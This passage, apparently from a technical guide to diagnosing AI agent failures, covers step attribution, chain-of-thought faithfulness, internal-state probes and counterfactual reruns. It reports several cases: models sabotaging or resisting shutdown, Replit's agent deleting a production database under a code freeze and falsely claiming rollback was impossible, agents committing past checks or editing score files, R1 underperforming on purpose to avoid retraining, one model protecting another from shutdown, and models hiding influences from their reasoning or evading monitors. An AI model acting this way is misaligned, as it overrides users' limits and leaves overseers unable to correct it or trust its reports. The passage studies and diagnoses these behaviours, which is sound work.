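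A person with a software-engineering background did little better. They marked a step in 23 of 30 failed runs, and two of those steps matched the largest drop.

The marked steps may still have contained mistakes. The models and the person looked for the first mistake, whereas the restarts measured a change in the agent's chance of success. If the refund agent always reads "delay" as days, its chance of success is as low before step 3 as after it, so the restarts would show no drop at the step an engineer most needs to fix. The measurements were also rough, because Shen and colleagues mostly used 16 restarts on each side of a marked step. They could easily have missed a real drop of 10 percentage points.

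However, abandoning a run at the step a model labeled and starting again did not improve the agent's estimated success rate. Using the measured chances to decide when to restart raised it from 44% to 57%. An engineer deciding when to abandon a run therefore shouldn't rely on a model's reading of the transcript. That reading may still help someone find a mistake worth fixing, but the experiment didn't test this.

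### Why the step is hard to find

A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result. In *MAESTRO*'s (2026) tests of multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures produced no explicit error. The systems returned plausible-looking answers, and someone had to inspect them to discover that they were unusable. The refund run would also have failed silently if the total had been €4,800, because the payment tool would have accepted the first batch.

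Later steps can also hide an earlier mistake by partly repairing the run. The refund agent was right to remove the duplicate rows at step 5, and a reader who saw this might trust the list of parcels more. Real runs often contain many mistakes, some of which the agent corrects. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs.

With so many errors to choose from, a later symptom can easily look like the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the agent directing the others based its plan on a PDF download that had never happened. AgentRx attributed the failure to step 51, where a safety filter did block a request, but the run had already gone wrong by then. An engineer who trusted this diagnosis would have adjusted the filter, and the agent could have made the same mistake again.

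Errors are harder to locate in long runs. The software runs that Deshpande and colleagues collected averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and their longest research run exceeded 7 million. Three of the eight models they tested couldn't process the software runs. People took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate a run, and having others check the labels brought the total to about two hours. AI agents can read far more text than this, as the Hugging Face investigation showed, but they can also leave out the event that matters.

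Annotators also don't always agree on what they are looking for. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as often ambiguous because choosing one may take a lot of expertise in the task. Clear rules help, such as the instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) for a model to choose the step that introduced a flawed strategy over later steps that repeat it, and to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates.

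Shared rules for choosing the step make labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Barke and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs using shared guidelines. But if annotators must always choose the earliest candidate, they can agree on a step that made no difference to the outcome. Even with a shared rubric, a person and Claude Opus 5.5 gave exactly the same answer for only 15 of 30 failed runs in Shen and colleagues' study.

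### Explaining the whole run

Many established explanation methods score how much each part of an input contributed to one output. For a program that sorts job advertisements, they might show that the word "software" led the program to put an advertisement in the IT category. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that a single output is the wrong unit to explain for agents, whose failures develop over a whole run. Each step's input includes the results of earlier steps, so an explanation of the last output can take as given a fact that the agent got wrong earlier.

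In the refund run, such a method might correctly show that the rejection message and the note about days influenced step 8, but it would not show that the note was wrong. To discover that, an investigator has to go back to step 3 and compare the note with the table.

Chaduvula and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on 50 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 read the transcripts and flagged six kinds of problem. It flagged the agent for losing track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this flag and 73.5% of those without it.

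The researchers then used SHAP, a standard scoring method, to rank the six flags by how much each one influenced a simple model's predictions of success. The ranking showed which problems were associated with failure in general but could not locate the mistake in a particular run.

The experiment is small and shows a correlation. Its percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper reports 28 and 22. The researchers didn't apply SHAP to the text that the agent read at each step, so they haven't shown how well it would work there. Their argument is still persuasive because it follows from how agents work. An explanation of one step can be useful, but it has to be connected to the steps that supplied its input.

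### Failures with several causes

Looking for one decisive step can also be a mistake. Nancy Leveson, a systems-safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that serious accidents often result from interactions between people, software, equipment and management, even when each part works as designed. An investigator can almost always trace the causes further back, so stopping at one "root cause" is partly arbitrary. Investigators who do so also tend to blame whoever or whatever was closest to the accident.

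In the refund run, naming step 3 puts the blame on the agent, but the shop had left the unit out of the column heading. It had also set a payment limit that anyone could get around by splitting a batch, and it didn't require a person to approve the refunds. If the shop only corrects how the agent reads this column, its controls will still be weak when the next mistaken payment is made. The Uber crash also had several causes: faulty predictions, delayed braking, a distracted operator and poor supervision.

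Systems with several agents create more opportunities for this kind of failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that such a system can fail in ways its individual agents do not, partly because each agent has only some of the information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because the causes can interact.

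Shen and colleagues' measurements also suggest that many failures do not come from a single step. They call a failure a "cliff" if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss in the agent's chance of success, and "erosion" if the loss is more spread out. Of the 162 steps the models marked, 109 were in runs that failed by erosion.

The best reply to Leveson's objection is that locating the step gives an investigator a place to start. Once they know that the agent misread the column at step 3, they can ask why the mistake was easy to make and why nothing caught it. By asking those questions, they find the missing unit and the weak payment limit. Without the step, they would have to examine every part of the shop's system.

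The formal definition can also be extended. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that an attribution can name several steps or a chain of causes. One way to do this is to find the smallest set of corrections that would have made the run succeed.

Suppose the agent in another refund run misreads the unit at step 3 and uses an outdated list of bank accounts at step 6. The run would still fail if only one mistake were corrected, so no single step meets Zhang and colleagues' definition. The smallest sufficient set is steps 3 and 6, and the shop has to fix both. In the original run, correcting step 3 alone would have been enough, and correcting step 8 alone might have been too. Fixing both would give the shop a second chance to catch the mistake.

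An investigator can treat standing conditions in the same way, even though they don't occur at any particular step.

| What could have been different | Kind of cause | Likely effect on the original run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the delays as hours | Step 3 | The right refunds go out |
| The agent asks why the total is so large | Step 8 | The wrong refunds stop; the right ones go out if it finds the unit error |
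| The column heading gives the unit | Condition | The agent probably avoids the mistake |
| The €5,000 limit applies to the whole day | Condition | The second batch stops, but the first €3,400 still goes out |
| A person must approve any batch resubmitted after a rejection | Condition | The wrong refunds stop if that person checks the list |

This also makes it easier to assign responsibility fairly. Nian and colleagues suggest that when several parts of a system produce an outcome together, an auditor should recover the network of interactions behind it instead of a single chain of command. For the refunds, that network would include the agent, whoever designed the table, and whoever set the payment limit.

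The number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of steps and conditions. Eight steps and three conditions can be combined in 2,047 ways, and a real run may have hundreds of steps. An investigator can't test every combination, but can start with the suspected step and the conditions that affected it, then rerun the agent to see which changes prevent the failure.

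## Using the model's own reasoning as evidence

Once an investigator has found the step where a run went wrong, they still need to know why the agent took it, and the evidence about that can conflict. Suppose the agent in the orders case wrote "this is the staging copy, so it's safe to drop" just before it deleted the production table. When the engineer asked why the next day, the agent replied that it had panicked over the failing test. Researchers with access to the model then found that the concept "production" had been strongly active inside it while it was writing "staging".

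| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the act | The model had put a fact, plan or doubt into words before it acted | That this drove the act, or that nothing else did |
| Explanation given afterwards | Leads that someone can check against the log | That the stated reason was present at the time |
| Measurement of internal states | Which concepts were active and, if researchers change them, whether they affected the act | That no other influence was at work |

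Neither the outcome nor the engineer's complaint can have shaped reasoning written beforehand, but that reasoning may still be unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reports what actually determined its behaviour. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers usually look for inconsistencies in what the model does because the factors that determine its behaviour are hard to observe directly.

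### How the hint experiments work

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted the design for 12 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. His version has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint. Say it picks C.
2. It gets the same question with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
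3. If the model switches to B, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it. Any other answer drops out of the analysis.
4. Another model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of influences that are acknowledged in a model's reasoning. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When training had rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the hints appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long, careful-looking argument was not evidence of honesty.

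Those models are now old, and Young's rates are higher. In 10,276 cases where a written hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Influences acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
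| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than they disclosed social pressure. This is mildly reassuring for safety investigations, but a disclosure rate depends heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young also used a second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and accepted any match. With this method, the disclosure rate for the professor hint was 97.3%. A model that mentions the professor and then argues for B on other grounds would pass the search but could fail the stricter judge.

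Young compared the two methods with each other, not with human labels, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. His hints were also more explicit than Chen and colleagues', which may help explain why he measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and they measured 39%.

With even a rough disclosure rate, an auditor can estimate how much it means when a model's reasoning doesn't mention an influence. In the email case, if the auditor starts with a 50% belief that the planted instruction caused the email, and the model discloses such influences 25% of the time and never invents one, finding no mention of the instruction lowers that probability to 43% (0.375 divided by 0.875). If the model discloses them 90% of the time, the probability falls to 9%. The omission is therefore weak evidence against the instruction being the cause with the first model and fairly strong evidence with the second, although a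 rate measured on exam questions won't transfer exactly to an agent's emails.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on these tests, but not perfectly.

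### Whether the model needed to write it down

Copying a hint takes hardly any computation, so these experiments test reasoning text where it is least likely to be informative. A conventional language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed series of layers. A short inference fits into one pass, but for a longer one the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, as a person does with long division on paper. If the model can't reach the answer without the text, the text must be part of the computation that produces the answer.

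In the orders case, a model could realize, without writing it down, that an empty table would make the test pass. A transcript that doesn't mention this shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't take it. The evidence would be stronger if the model had needed to work out which of 40 linked tables to alter, because that would be hard to plan without writing some of the plan down.

The text a model writes while reasoning can be necessary for its performance and still mislead a reader. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that a model may need the extra computation it does while writing, even though the words don't reflect that computation. Researchers can alter the text and check whether the model performs worse. If it does, this shows that the model was using the text, but not that a reader has understood how.

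Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as reporting that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Press reports attributed this kind of ability to a looped design, in which a model can pass its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, though OpenAI had not categorically confirmed that Astra uses one. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they feared other developers would extend the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

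### What developers reported in 2026

Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for. A model's reasoning can leave out some influences and still reveal a plan to cheat, so monitorability doesn't require perfect faithfulness.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which reports the decline at most output lengths for "full-context" monitoring, where the monitor has access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

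OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. They show what the model can do, but not how often an ordinary failure would leave no trace in its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text and took this to mean that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

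Some measures of good behaviour also depend on the reasoning text, which makes it harder to compare models. For example, OpenAI counts how often a model thinks about how it will be graded or monitored instead of just doing the task. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that this count covers only what the model writes in its chain of thought. If a newer model writes fewer of these thoughts down, the count falls whether or not the behaviour has become rarer.

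Other developers' reports are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic's recent system cards consistently report some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the more powerful models. The developers use different tests, many of them private, so nobody can reliably rank the models. An investigator should look for results on the exact model in the log, because a finding about GPT-5.6 Sol may not hold for Astra.

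Davies and Bearman also want developers to disclose how much better a monitor performs with the model's reasoning than with its actions alone. This figure would help an investigator decide how much time to spend on the reasoning. A drop in the figure would be a problem only if it came from poorer reasoning text, and it could instead come from better methods of analysing actions.

### Clipped wording and missing text

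Sometimes the reasoning is in the log but hard to read. Davies and Bearman cite Schoen and colleagues, who saw advanced models drift from standard English and use words in unnatural ways. In one report on misconduct by its agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning.

Paraphrasing a model's reasoning can prejudge the question under investigation. Suppose the agent in the orders case had written only "orders tbl, staging prob, drop, test green". One reader might expand this to "The table is probably the staging copy, so I can drop it, and then the test will pass." Another might write "I could check whether this is staging, but dropping the table will make the test pass." Because each reader added words the agent didn't write, the first version describes a mistake and the second describes a shortcut. An investigator should keep the original next to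 any paraphrase, and ask a second reader to paraphrase it without seeing the first version.

To track how legible a model's reasoning is, Davies and Bearman propose scoring it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores after researchers calibrated it against human ratings. A high score would mean only that people can read the reasoning, since a false explanation can also be clear.

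Many companies don't have the original text of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what developers offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers of its reasoning models a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the tokens. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, depending on the setting, and some of its most powerful models returned no reasoning by default. A customer who never checked this setting could discover after a failure that the log contained no reasoning.

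Developers may withhold a model's raw reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But an investigator who sees only a summary can't tell what is missing. If the summary doesn't mention a test, the agent may never have considered the test, or the summary may have omitted it.

Keeping only the final answer loses much of the evidence in the reasoning text. Using a simple keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A log should therefore record whether each piece of reasoning is raw, summarised or absent, so that nobody mistakes a summary for everything the model wrote.

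### The Replit agent's account of its own failure

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nothing was supposed to change. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had told him the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version because the agent had destroyed every version. He then found that the rollback worked.

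Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that includes "any database changes", so accurate information existed. But the same description refers to the "development environment", so an agent could have inferred that rollback did not cover production data. To distinguish these possibilities, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read about rollbacks, whether it had tried one, and what reasoning it wrote before it answered.

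When Lemkin pressed the agent about the deletion, it also gave an explanation, which Tom's Hardware quotes as an admission that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission. An investigator should treat the agent's statements differently because only some of them can be checked. The log can show which commands the agent ran and whether anyone had approved them, and an investigator can find out whether a rollback is possible by trying it on a copy. But no ordinary record can confirm that the agent panicked, and it isn't clear what the word would mean for a language model.

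Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a planning-only mode for the agent. None of these fixes depends on whether the agent panicked. But if Lemkin had acted on the agent's claim about the rollback, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Like the PocketOS agent's account, this explanation came on request after the damage. A model can also argue for a choice it did not make. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it seemed to have picked the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model then argued for that option.

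When the researchers instead gave the model a false statement of fact or an obviously wrong preference for someone else, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. So the model was good at rejecting clear errors but poor at disowning a choice that could be defended. An agent's reasons for its actions are often defensible in the same way.

Some evidence supports self-explanations. Davies and Bearman cite a study of 18 advanced models by Mayne and colleagues, who argue that such explanations help predict how a model will behave. An explanation is useful to an investigator if it implies a prediction they can test. "I panicked" implies very little, whereas "I thought the table was in staging" implies that the agent would have left the table alone if the tool had clearly labelled it as production.

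### What internal states can add

Researchers can sometimes look for considerations that the model didn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues, working at Anthropic, developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal numbers into a ranked list of words. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers at that layer for one token, and h_final is the list at the last layer for that token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list would shift the second, and E is the average over many positions in 1,000 varied texts. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ, then turning the result into words the way the model normally does, gives the words that this internal state tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging picks out the words the model is generally disposed to produce, whatever it writes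 on this occasion.

The method provides evidence about the earlier case in which Claude Opus 4.5 left out planted search results about Anthropic and invented others. While the model was reading the planted results, the top words from the lens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This fits the benign explanation that the model took the material for an attack, but it doesn't prove that the model left the material out for that reason.

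Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which testers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" became active inside the model as it typed the false values. The transcript already showed the edit, but the activation adds some evidence that the model wasn't simply confused about what it was doing.

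To validate a reading of a model's internal state, researchers change that state and see whether the behaviour changes with it. In an example from Anthropic, Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the pattern for "spider" was active inside it although the word appears nowhere in the text. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", so the model had been using the concept to reach its answer.

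In a safety test by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but its internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the emails. The researchers then suppressed the patterns for about 30 such words and ran the test 180 more times. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of these runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of them (7%).

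Recognising the test had therefore contributed to the model's good behaviour. It was not the only reason, because the model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds. An investigator with only the original transcripts could have seen that the model suspected a test, but not whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

Another check is to use the lens on models with a known hidden goal. One model had learned to do what a flawed scoring system rewarded and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens readings on ordinary questions, but never in those of a comparison model. In a similar test, however, words such as "secretly" and "trick" were already prominent in a model that had been trained on documents describing ways to cheat but not yet rewarded for cheating. Such words can reveal a disposition, but they don't prove that the model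 is deceiving anyone at that moment.

A word's absence from the lens's readings is even less conclusive. The lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also don't claim that all of a model's strategic reasoning passes through the states they can read. In one experiment, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in those states changed Claude's answer when it was asked to name a passage's language, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A well-practised form of misconduct might likewise not appear in the lens's readings.

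These measurements are not yet routinely included in failure logs, mainly because a company that rents a commercial model has no access to its internal numbers. Even with access, someone usually has to recompute the numbers for the run. The lens then produces a list of words for every layer and token, so an investigator searching thousands of lists may find a suspicious word by chance. To reduce this risk, investigators should decide which words and steps to examine before looking.

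Anthropic has published its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. So a company that runs an open model could try the method now, but would first have to validate the readings on that model.

### The best evidence available, or testimony to check

Some researchers regard reasoning text as the best evidence available on why an agent acted. Davies and Bearman call reading it one of the most valuable tools for overseeing advanced AI. The text is cheap to store, people can usually read it, and the model writes it before anyone knows how the run will end. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI says reading its models' reasoning has helped it reduce their misconduct. In the Hugging Face investigation, raw reasoning also showed the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

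People who hold this view can accept the hint experiments. As Young recounts, Baker and colleagues argued that reasoning only has to correlate with behaviour that matters for safety to be useful for monitoring, even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation.

The more cautious position is that an investigator has to corroborate a model's reasoning text. A model can leave out something that influenced it, and Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessors had. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing about misconduct, the model may stop writing about it but continue to do it. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer trained on the reasoning text. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that auditors need methods besides reading the chain of thought.

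The cautious position is the better guide for investigating a particular failure, but it doesn't require giving all reasoning text the same weight. When an agent writes that its user has not authorised an action and then takes it, the text is strong evidence that the agent had registered the restriction. An innocent explanation deserves more suspicion because either a confused model or a deceptive one could write it. Incriminating text needs checking too, since a model may consider a forbidden plan and then act for another reason.

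In the example that opened this section, the agent wrote that the table was the staging copy. If the environment tool had returned "staging", that was a reasonable mistake. If it had returned "production", the internal reading suggests that the model had registered the right name. But "production" could have been active just because the word was in the tool's reply, and the agent could still have confused the two. The later remark about panic doesn't show whether the agent was confused or taking a shortcut. To find out, the company has to check whether the agent would still delete the table without a failing test.

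## Testing a proposed cause by changing one thing and running again

An investigator who suspects that a failing test led the agent to delete the orders table can run the agent again without the failing test, keeping everything else the same, and check whether it still deletes the table. Counterfactual reruns like this are the main tool of model forensics, the work of distinguishing mistakes from misalignment.

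*Model Incrimination* uses a simple protocol: read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test them by changing the prompt or the environment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the essay that announced the paper, adds practical advice. Together they suggest the following procedure:

1. List the causes that could explain the action, including dull ones such as a misread instruction.
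2. Work out what each cause predicts if one condition changes, and look for a change on which the predictions differ.
3. Run the original and the changed version many times.
4. Compare how often the failure occurs in each.
5. Look for evidence against the explanation that now seems best.

The essay illustrates this with the model Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to add an automatic check for type errors (mismatched kinds of data) to a software library and then commit a file. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi committed the file without fixing them, against its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

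The researchers tested whether Kimi took the shortcut to avoid effort by reducing the number of errors it had to fix. Kimi took the shortcut steadily less often as they removed errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. They also asked Kimi about the situation in the third person to test whether it had misunderstood the task. It never advised leaving the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood, so the shortcut looked deliberate.

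The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it knew, they expected it to choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut. It did not. This is only weak evidence that Kimi didn't know, because it may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take the shortcut but not to hide it. The evidence would be stronger if the same test had detected a model already known to hide its work.

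### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, two groups used reruns to investigate why models interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported the original experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that the computer they were running on would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, which let it finish the problems.

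When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. One possible explanation was that the models valued their own survival. Critics proposed the simpler explanation that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the problems.

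The researchers then tried four clearer prompts, all of which told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. The strongest added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Sabotage became less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often prevented the shutdown. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow it.

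Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to run a command repeatedly to collect maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. On its third use of the command, it learned that the next use would shut down the machine. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that when it didn't comply, it was trying to complete the task or save its progress. They then varied the instructions and the timing, and ran each version 1,000 times.

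| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions also say that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

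The clarified instructions also stopped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from resisting, in 500 runs each. A strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance when Gemini was told that it would be wiped and when the shutdown came after the task. Ambiguity about priorities predicts the results in both cases.

Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediately running the command as non-compliance, so a model that first tried to submit its answers early would fail. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. This difference may explain why Gemini always complied with Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown but complied only 84% of the time with a similar one in Google DeepMind's test.

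The clarified version also made two changes at once, stating the priority and telling Gemini to keep running the command. The researchers added the second instruction because they had noticed that Gemini sometimes ran no command, mistakenly treating that as the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining how to comply. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

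Palisade's clearer prompts were also less effective than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind tried them in its own environment, so wording evidently mattered a great deal. A commenter on Palisade's post suspected that the models were acting as if a hidden grader would reward them for finishing the task, and rewrote the instructions to award points for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. The commenter had refined the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini and clarified other parts of the task, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the points.

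The researchers and their critics disagree about what it means when a clear instruction removes the behaviour. One critic of the Google DeepMind post argued that a model may work out that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task, but give more weight to an explicit order. A clear instruction would then stop the behaviour but not the reasoning behind it, which could lead to other harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid. One of the researchers replied that a model pursuing its user's task is much less worrying than one with its own goal that persists across tasks, because the user can change the task.

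The experiments count against a strong survival drive in the models that complied. They don't show how those models would handle a conflict their instructions don't cover. Google DeepMind sees the results as evidence of a risk of accidents, since users can't specify what an agent should do in every situation.

Ambiguity may also explain less in other models. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that in Palisade's later tests, stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade's possible explanations included ambiguity and survival behaviour, but it said these "can't be the whole explanation". But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

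According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs when the two had a history of positive interactions. A Google DeepMind team had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz prompts contained no such language, so that emphasis can't explain their result. Protecting another model may have different causes from self-preservation, and finding them would take further reruns.

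BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an account of a one-week replication, proposes a useful next test of whether resistance can return after the instructions are clarified, for example under greater pressure to finish the task. If it did, ambiguous instructions would be a less likely explanation.

### Rerunning the deleted table

Suppose the transcript of the orders case contains all three suspected causes: the vague instruction, the wrong environment name and the failing test. The company builds a copy of its systems where no real data is at risk. We would expect different results there depending on which of the three caused the failure.

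| Suspected cause | If the instruction names the table and environment | If the tool returns "production" | If the test passes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | Fewer deletions | Little change | Little change |
| Wrong environment name | Little change | Fewer deletions | Little change |
| Shortcut to pass the test | Little change | Little change | Fewer deletions |

The company runs the original version 50 times, and the agent deletes the production table in 18 of those runs. The company then runs two variants 50 times each.

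| Version | Deletions | Rate | Drop from original | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 18 of 50 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Clear instruction | 2 of 50 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| Correct environment name | 17 of 50 | 0.34 | 0.02 | -0.17 to 0.21 |

The interval allows for chance, since the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next. For rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the usual approximation is

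(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the clear instruction, the square root is about 0.073, so the margin is 0.14 on either side of 0.32. The whole interval is above zero, which is good evidence that clarifying the instruction reduces deletions.

The margin for the environment name is 19 percentage points. Correcting the name might make no difference, or it might reduce the rate by as much as 21 percentage points. Fifty runs are too few to support a report that the tool "had no effect". Narrowing the margin to 5 percentage points would take about 700 runs of each version.

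The company should still try the version in which the test passes. An agent that is willing to take shortcuts might obey a clear instruction, as the critic of the shutdown experiments suggested, and that would produce the same drop to 2 deletions. If the agent deletes the table about as often when the test passes, the company can largely rule out the shortcut as the cause. If deletions fall sharply, a clear instruction will prevent this loss, but the agent may take other shortcuts that nobody has forbidden.

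### Checking that the change worked

Changing one line of a prompt can do less than the investigator intended. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson investigated why DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test. According to a document R1 had read, if it scored above 50%, it would be retrained to remove its abilities instead of being released. R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs, possibly to preserve itself, but its reasoning showed that it was often unsure whether the user wanted it to score badly.

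Clarifying what the user wanted reduced the rate to 4.2%, but only when the researchers combined several edits. Some edits had much weaker effects alone, so an investigator who tried just one might have wrongly rejected confusion as the cause. Aditya and Gerson recommend reading the model's reasoning after each change to see whether it understood the situation as intended. They also try to change the same factor in several ways, because different edits are unlikely to have the same side effects.

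One cause can also hide the effect of another. In a further experiment, Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve a fundraising email to investors and found that the company's main client was using its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. Moving the client to Sweden lowered this only to 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But after the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country mattered, but the other reasons had been enough to prompt disclosure without it.

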